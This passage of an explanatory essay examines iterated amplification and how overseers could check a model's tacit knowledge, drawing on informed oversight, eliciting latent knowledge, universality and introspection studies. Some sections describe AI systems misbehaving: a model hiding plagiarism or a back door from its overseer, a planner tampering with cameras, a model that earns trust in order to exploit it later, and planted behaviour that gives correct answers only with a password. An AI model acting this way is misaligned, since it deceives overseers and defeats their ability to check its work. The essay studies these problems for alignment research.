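Learning the prior removes part of the tacit-knowledge objection, because the search produces z from examples of the expert's work and the expert doesn't have to explain anything. But another person still has to be able to apply the knowledge in z, and Polanyi's medical students couldn't use their textbooks' descriptions of symptoms at the bedside.

Barnes raises the same difficulty, that it is probably much harder to explain how to recognise dog breeds than to teach it with examples. Looking for features that can be described in words may work less well than "non-verbal, unconscious pattern-recognition". Christiano likewise pointed out that the basic version would not even match a person who had spent years practising on D. The letter-counting experiment of Dubiński and colleagues is also discouraging, because written instructions helped the language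 model far less than training on examples did, though people might get more out of a good text than that model did.

Part of the remedy may be to let z contain more than words. Barnes suggests a diagram of the key features of each breed. She also considers making z a neural network with written notes about its parts, such as a note that neuron 327 responds to dog ears. The search would adjust the weights and the notes together. People can use such a network without understanding all of it. A blind person who had only text would have to work out the edges in a picture pixel by pixel, but with the network they could easily combine the outputs of the parts that detect floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats.

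The prior now has to cover the notes as well as the dogs. A false note that labels a snow detector as a husky detector would fit D as well as an accurate note would. But if people can see that snow alone activates the supposed husky detector, they will rate the combination as implausible.

OpenAI's Microscope gives this version some support. It is a collection of images that show what the parts of several vision networks respond to, and Barnes reports that its makers learned a lot from it about telling dog breeds apart. But people are unusually good at learning from pictures, and Barnes finds it much less clear how to help a person understand instructions about how proteins fold. No one knows which notes would let people use everything a network has learned.

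### When z is too long to read

A z that contained everything a large network knows would be far too long for one person to read. Christiano first imagined it as a library of books, which people would use with the help of amplification or debate. If the library were trillions of words long, another network could replace it and produce any word on request. It would be better if that network unpacked a tree one step at a time, as with the compressed messages. About a year later, Christiano had moved away from this idea and thought that z would have to reflect the structure of the directly trained network and be roughly as large as its weights.

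A long z is easier for people to use than to judge. To name the breed of one dog, a person needs only the pages about similar dogs. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to answering questions with a few hours on Wikipedia. To judge Prior(z), people have to estimate the probability that everything in z is true. If z contains 1,000 independent statements, each 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about one in 23,000.

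Statements in a real z would not be independent. Irving, in *Learning the smooth prior*, imagines four slightly different wordings of the sentence about the wolf-like husky, each with a probability of 0.9. The probability that all four are true is also about 0.9, because they are true or false together. Adding an unrelated statement that tomatoes are usually red lowers it to about 0.8. Treating all five as independent would give 0.59. People also can't simply sort the statements into separate groups, because a network that generates them can move from huskies to tomatoes in tiny steps, with every sentence closely related to its neighbours.

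Rohin Shah suggested settling the matter by debate. One debater might put the probability of the text z at 10⁻³⁰ and the other at 10⁻²⁴. They would divide the text in half, find the half they disagree about, and repeat this until they reach a single sentence. Irving objected that the judge must then assess that sentence given everything else in z. He didn't know what such a debate would look like or whether people could check it.

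Irving hoped people might work out the whole from judgements about a few statements at a time. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this can fail. Suppose the three statements about a roll are "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4". Any two are both true only when the roll is 1, which happens a quarter of the time, and then the third is true as well. If "2 or 3" replaces "1 or 4", any two are still both true a quarter of the time, but all three are never true together. A judge who knew only the probabilities for pairs could not tell these cases apart, and a dishonest debater could exploit that.

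Contradictions between distant parts of z are also easy to miss. In an economic example that Irving borrowed, a stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, while a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. An AI system could recommend each policy in a separate conversation without anyone noticing the conflict. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, proposed letting debaters cite what their opponent would have answered to a different question. This would expose conflicts that fit into a short argument, but not those spread across too many statements to show to a person.

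Judging a long z as a whole therefore runs into the original objection again.

### Tests up to 2026

No one appears to have published a test of the complete scheme. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes mentioned doing a few machine learning experiments "kind of related to imitative generalization". She said the researchers had nothing in mind yet that seemed likely to work, though the direction seemed right. She saw knowledge that only intuition can justify as a large gap in amplification and debate. She thought it plausible that adding imitative generalisation would let these methods cover every way of knowing things, but she wasn't confident.

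Work by Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) comes close to one part of the proposal, using language to pass on lessons from experience. They used a pretrained language model to estimate what advice a person with given beliefs would offer. This lets their learning agents write advice for others and treat the advice they receive as evidence, alongside their own experience. But these agents represent what they know as structured models of the world that a computer can run, so their knowledge is explicit before they put it into words. Learning the prior would have to make explicit, in words, patterns that start out in a network's weights.

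## Can the next round use and check an intuition that comes without reasons?

After distillation, what the model has learned is in its weights, and H can access it in the next round only by asking the model questions. Suppose H is protecting a company's network and asks whether a proposed change to the firewall is safe. The model answers "no". It learned to judge such changes from a hundred thousand earlier cases, and its training data contains no description of what the unsafe changes had in common.

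To use this verdict and reject the change, H only needs to know how often the model is right. To check the verdict, H has to examine the reasons for it, such as a port that the change would leave open, but the model may have none to give.

If the intuition is a shortcut for reasoning, H can recover the reasons by splitting the question again. For example, if the model's verdict is that sugar dissolves better than salt, H can ask it how many grams of each dissolve in a litre and redo the comparison. This takes a few extra calls, so H can do it for a sample of verdicts. But an intuition learned as a pattern from experience may not break down into smaller questions whose answers add up to the verdict.

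### Informed oversight

Christiano calls this checking problem informed oversight. The overseer has to be able to work out any information the model has about how good a proposed action is. In one of his early examples, a model has to produce original art, but the overseer can't tell original work from plagiarism. The model gets the same reward for both, even though it may have information about which it has produced.

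*Informed oversight*, an Arbital article on AI alignment, states the problem formally. An agent A chooses an action y, and an overseer B, who wants U(y) to be high, gives A the reward B(y). This works if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning that A can't predict the direction of its error. Suppose B rates a firewall change at 9, but A can tell that the change opens a back door and is worth only 1. A can then predict that the rating is eight points too high, and training on B's ratings rewards A for finding more changes like it.

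According to Arbital, the problem can arise even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. Dai guessed that this happens because the model's weights hold lessons from all its training, while the overseer starts fresh on each question. He suggested letting the overseer look at the training data. Christiano agreed that access to the data keeps the problem from being hopeless, but he saw no guarantee that the overseer could learn as much from the data as gradient descent had. For example, a worker with 15 minutes can't read a million words of case histories.

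Dai also asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action it didn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work well because of regularities that are very hard to discover, and he thought these regularities might be important to how people act intelligently. A system that refused these actions would lose to rivals that took them. Amplification might eventually explain them, but by then the model would have found more sophisticated actions that the overseer couldn't explain either.

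Another remedy is to make the model explain itself. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* considers rewarding an agent for the overseer's rating of its action plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. This fails when a good explanation would lower the rating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plagiarised painting earns 9 points if the overseer thinks it is original and 2 if the agent admits the copying, and that a full explanation earns 3 more. The agent then earns 5 points for admitting the copying and 9 for keeping quiet.

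With a bonus of 8 points, the agent would do better by being honest, since the confession would now earn 10. But a bonus that large would also favor honest work the agent can explain over better work that relies on tacit skill. A mediocre painting worth 3 points would earn 11 if the agent explained every decision, while an excellent one worth 9 that it couldn't explain would earn 9.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* relies instead on random audits of the model's actions, with severe punishment if its answers suggest it is working against the user. The FAQ concedes that nothing guarantees that the model's answers match its reasoning, but it expects honesty to be the easiest policy because false accounts tend to be inconsistent. This argument is weakest for a pattern that nobody can put into words. The model then has no true account that the overseer could follow, so the audit may just train it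 to give plausible reasons.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar danger. A model learns to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner uses the predictions to choose actions whose results look good. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering internally, since it needs to do so to predict the pictures, but the pictures don't show it. Training the model to answer questions about what is really happening may not fix this, because a model that reports what a person would conclude from the pictures gives the same answers, in every case people can check, as one that answers from its internal representation of what happened.

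### Knowing at least what the model knows

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano proposes that an overseer should be universal, meaning a question-answering system that is better informed than any simpler computation it might have to oversee. Most computations don't produce explicit statements of belief, so the definition allows any reasonable way of inferring their beliefs from behaviour. For example, a chess program's moves might imply that it values a pawn at three tempi (a tempo is the time taken by one move).

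Let E¹[X] be the overseer's estimate of some quantity X and E²[X] the estimate inferred from the model. A third party with beliefs E judges between them. From this viewpoint, E¹ dominates E² if

E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of estimates. Suppose the third party learns that the overseer puts the chance of a break-in at 10 per cent, while the model's behaviour implies 60 per cent. If the overseer dominates the model, the third party's own estimate is 10 per cent. The overseer must already have taken account of whatever led the model to 60. Christiano calls this relation epistemic dominance.

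The standard is demanding because it covers methods that nobody understands. Suppose a computation searches through simple programs until it finds one that labels a set of pictures correctly, then runs that program on a new picture. The program's success on the old pictures is a reason to expect it to be right about the new one. To meet the standard, an overseer has to learn everything the program's method implies about the new picture, even without an explanation of why the program works.

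Christiano's most detailed example is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise. It fills in a large table, where the entry in row i and column j stands for the probability that properties i and j of the world are both true. The entries have to satisfy rules. For instance, if properties i and j together imply property k, then entry (i, j) can't be larger than entry (i, k). The program reports only the entry in the top left corner, which is its forecast.

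A long run of good forecasts supports that one entry. The rest of the table may contain thousands of other beliefs, but nobody has labelled the rows. Christiano suggests that the overseer search for a labelling that makes the program's rules agree with known facts. A good labelling would explain both why the rules hold and why the forecasts succeed, which makes it more credible than two unrelated explanations. He hopes that finding the labelling isn't much harder than finding the program, but he calls the discussion "pretty speculative" and says he worries most about opaque computations that "just work".

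Universality also conflicts with limiting what H may see. A low-bandwidth H loses any knowledge that a person can use only on large inputs, so someone who sees the whole input wouldn't regard a group of such workers as better informed. Christiano suggested judging the group from a similarly limited viewpoint, but Dai saw no reason to trust that viewpoint. Christiano answered that it should be fairly reassuring if someone who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to behave well, even though the AI might cause a disaster that a chemist would have foreseen. He expected the definition of universality to change before anyone had to rely on it.

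### Programming by small nudges

Dai thought that informed oversight might undermine the reason for using machine learning. If the overseer understands everything the model does, then training amounts to programming the model by hand, through many small adjustments from a random starting point. The overseer might do better to write the program directly. Hand-written programs generally can't compete with machine learning on the tasks where people use it, and this restricted form of programming seemed even less likely to. If the overseer doesn't understand everything, the model contains knowledge that nobody has explained, which is what informed oversight was meant to prevent.

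Christiano replied that the overseer needs to understand the knowledge the model contains, which is less than understanding everything the model does. His example was linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data. He thought a regression probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, yet running one is much easier than choosing the weights by hand. Dai asked if the overseer needed to understand only enough to rule out malicious behaviour. Christiano said that the requirement doesn't depend on what counts as malicious. But informed oversight does narrow the requirement to knowledge that bears on how good an action is. If a model protects a network, the overseer doesn't need to know how the model lays out its memory, but does need to know about a back door.

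The small student that learned to compare transit designs shows how this could work. Its training produced a rule that an extra year of building offsets about two thirds of a minute saved. H might not have been able to state that rate beforehand, but could read it from the student's two weights and judge whether it was sensible. H could therefore check the rule without having to write it or accept it unexplained. This is harder with a language model, which has billions of unlabeled weights instead of two with known meanings. When a model learns from experience, the information the overseer needs may be the whole pattern it has learned, and then leaving out irrelevant detail doesn't make the overseer's task much smaller.

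### Trusting a good record

People often rely on judgements they can't explain because those judgements have been right before. Christiano allows a universal reasoner to do the same. H can ask, as an ordinary subquestion, how often the model's verdicts on firewall changes have been correct, and rely on the next one accordingly. The reasoner has to do more only when the intuition also reflects facts that the track record can't confirm. If Ramanujan's guesses about theorems kept turning out to be provable, H could trust his next guess of that kind, but not everything else that the same intuition suggested.

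The record has a gap, however. Compare three hypotheses about a model that has given 500 correct verdicts out of 500 that H could check:

| Hypothesis | Probability of 500 correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Each verdict has a 99 per cent chance of being right | About 1 in 150 |
| The model is always right | 1 |
| The model is right whenever H can check, and unreliable otherwise | 1 |

The record counts heavily against the first hypothesis but fits the other two equally well. If H initially thought general reliability was four times as likely as reliability only in checkable cases, the odds are still four to one after 500 verdicts, or after a million. Dai worried that the probability of the unwelcome hypothesis could remain close to 50 per cent, which would be especially dangerous in a scheme that relies on such judgements repeatedly.

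Christiano asked where the 50 per cent came from. He also thought that a model that failed only in uncheckable cases would probably not be catastrophic unless it was pursuing a goal of its own. It might, for example, tell the truth to earn trust and exploit that trust later. H would then have to know what was going on inside the model, because the model's record of correct verdicts would not help.

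Random audits narrow the gap if a slow, laborious investigation can show whether any given verdict is right. The model can't then tell which of its verdicts will be checked, so every case is in effect checkable. Such audits would work for a forecast or a chess move, but they work less well for a claim that a translation is too cold in tone, when the only people who can judge it have an unspoken skill that the system lacks.

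### Putting a learned pattern back into words

H could check an intuition much more easily if the model could state it, and *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is sometimes possible. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of small facts that all depended on something the examples never stated. One set gave distances and directions from known places to a city identified only by a code name such as "City 50337". A typical example said that City 50337 was 16,900 km from Sydney. When the researchers later asked what City 50337 was, the model answered Paris, with none of the examples in its prompt and without reasoning in writing.

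| Training examples | What the model could do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Distances from five unnamed cities to places at least 2,000 km away | Name the right city in 56 per cent of answers |
| Single flips of biased coins | Seldom state the bias correctly, but lean towards the right value |
| Inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions | Write correct code for most of the simplest ones |
| Inputs and outputs from a mixture of two unnamed functions | Pick out the pair somewhat more often than a baseline |
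| Whether sums of hidden variables, each 0 or 1, are odd or even | Give the right value of a variable a probability of 80 per cent on average |

No single example could have revealed which coin was used, because telling a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that does so 80 per cent of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90 per cent confidence. The researchers trained 24 copies of GPT-3.5, each on one of the two kinds of coin, and correctly identified the coin for 22 of them from the probability each copy gave to a bias of 80 per cent. They did the same for all eight copies of GPT-4.

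GPT-3.5 did worse when it read the examples in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. With up to 200 examples in the prompt, it essentially failed on the cities, the coins and the hidden variables, and did better on the functions. Treutlein and colleagues had chosen tasks to show off what training can do, and made no special effort to improve the prompts. Still, the fine-tuned model did what a defender of distillation needs, which is to learn a pattern that no message stated and then put it in a message that the next H could read.

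H can also check that message without knowing how the model produced it. If the message is that a function divides its input by three and rounds down, H can try the rule on 19 and see whether the recorded output is 6. If the message is that the city is Paris, H can measure the distance to Sydney. A stated rule that fits new data is useful even if the network computes its answers in some other way.

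The patterns in these tests all had short names, and the model already knew ideas such as Paris and division from its earlier training, so it only had to find which familiar idea fitted the data. It did well with functions that added an unfamiliar number, such as x + 883, but struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. Results varied between runs and with the wording of the question, and the researchers judged that models of the time were unlikely to identify patterns this way in realistic, more complicated settings. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were given. A doctor's feel for a disease may not match any familiar idea, in which case it may have no short name.

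Later work trains models to report what they have learned. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), researchers first train many versions of a language model, each to show one known behaviour. The models in one group, for example, answer mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. The researchers then train a single small addition to the weights, the introspection adapter, which makes each version describe its own behaviour. They apply the same adapter to versions it was not trained on and have another language model score the descriptions from 1 to 10.

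These reports can be false. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a second training stage that earlier researchers added to reduce "hallucinated self-reports", or descriptions of changes that training had not made. *Introspection Adapters* uses pairs of descriptions, in which one is true of the model and the other describes an unrelated behaviour.

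The larger limit for tacit knowledge is that the adapter's training labels cover only behaviours that the researchers planted and could describe. The adapter would have to generalise from those to patterns that nobody has described, for which there are no labels to score its descriptions against. H could test a description against the model's behaviour on new cases, as with the function that divides by three, but only if the description were precise enough to predict something.

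Chess gives a reason to doubt that human words will always fit what a network has learned. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) looked for human ideas inside a 270-million-weight transformer that plays at grandmaster level. The early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which are responsible for the network's strong play. The network may still use those ideas there in a form that the researchers' method couldn't read, but H would have the same trouble reading them.

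### Teaching the overseer by example

If the model can't explain a pattern, H might learn it from examples, as the model did. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four chess grandmasters in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They searched AlphaZero's internal activations for concepts without deciding in advance which ones to look for, and represented each concept as a direction in those activations. They kept the concepts that were new compared with human play and that another network could learn from sample positions.

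The grandmasters first solved puzzles that illustrated these concepts. They then saw the moves AlphaZero preferred in those positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. They received no definitions in words. All four did better on the new positions than on the first puzzles. Four players are too few to measure how large the gain is, but Schut and colleagues conclude that some of AlphaZero's knowledge was new to people and that people can learn it.

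This is distillation in the opposite direction, with a person as the student. It offers a way around Harth's argument that H can't acquire new primitives. A grandmaster who has absorbed a concept can use it both to choose questions and to judge the answers. A grandmaster can also test an unfamiliar move by playing out what follows, which turns part of the intuition back into reasoning.

Iterated amplification as Christiano describes it has little room for such lessons. Each worker begins every question afresh, so H would have to learn between rounds and would change from one round to the next. Anyone who had tested the old H for dangerous inputs would have to test the new one too. A low-bandwidth H couldn't take the lessons at all, since there are far more possible chess positions than the 10⁸ inputs that Christiano considered probably safe. The grandmasters in the study also had years of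 experience, and an H who had never played chess would learn little from the same positions.

### Errors over many rounds

If H can't check the model's verdicts and uses them anyway, mistakes pass into the next set of training examples. A simple calculation shows how fast they could grow. Suppose every answer in a round depends on three verdicts, and one wrong verdict is enough to make the answer wrong. Suppose also that the errors are independent, that H makes no mistakes, and that the student copies the answers exactly. If ε_n is the model's error rate after n rounds, then

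ε_(n+1) = 1 − (1 − ε_n)³

and therefore

ε_n = 1 − (1 − ε_0)^(3^n)

A model that starts with one error per thousand verdicts is wrong more than half the time after six rounds, because each answer depends on 3⁶ = 729 original verdicts.

The usual reply is reliability amplification, or voting among copies of the model. If H takes the majority verdict of three copies and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with a probability of

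3ε² − 2ε³

If each call has an error rate of one in a thousand, a vote's error rate is about three in a million. An answer that combines three such verdicts has an error rate of about nine in a million, so the model improves with every round. Under these assumptions, voting lowers the error rate each round as long as it starts below about one in eight. Voting takes nine calls per answer instead of three.

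The outcome is very different if all the copies share some errors. The last column of the table assumes that half of the original errors are shared. Error rates are in per cent.

| Rounds | One copy per verdict | Majority of three, independent errors | Majority of three, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | Under 0.0001 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 7.8 | Under 0.0001 | 4.0 |
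| 6 | 51.8 | Under 0.0001 | 30.6 |

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, since a single wrong verdict often won't spoil an answer and H will notice some absurd results. But it is optimistic to assume that the copies err independently, because they have identical weights and would all share any leaning the student picked up through subliminal learning.

In Christiano's version of reliability amplification, three copies talk and each proposes an action before they vote. Each copy approves the proposals it finds acceptable, and the system picks one of those with the most approvals. *Universality and security amplification* expresses the hope that combining copies in a way like this could turn one bad day in a million into one in a billion.

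The discussion is necessary because open questions have many good answers. If a model chooses at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, three copies will rarely propose the same thing, so counting matching proposals can't expose the bad one. The copies have to recognise it themselves. They can rate each other's proposals by intuition, without giving reasons, but then the ratings have the same blind spots as the proposals. If a copy could give its reasons, the others could look for a faulty step.

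The method also requires that no faulty copy be much more capable than the others, because it could steer them towards failures too subtle for them to notice. Arguing also lowers the copies' ability, because it takes time they could have spent on the question. Christiano's condition for success is that amplification gains more ability for a given loss of reliability than reliability amplification loses in restoring it. Suppose each round of amplification adds one unit of ability and triples the error rate, while a round of discussion lowers ability by one unit and cuts the error rate by a factor of 100. Four rounds of amplification multiply the errors by 81, and one round of discussion more than reverses this, for a net gain of three units. Christiano thinks cascading failures could be fatal to the whole approach if reliability amplification doesn't work well.

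*Paul's research agenda FAQ* addresses the worry that a model would lose many subtle details of its alignment over 100 rounds of imitation. It expects training on scores to provide most of the protection, partly by rewarding each new model for answering questions about its own thinking. That requires models to describe all their reasoning in terms people can follow, which the FAQ lists as a major open problem.
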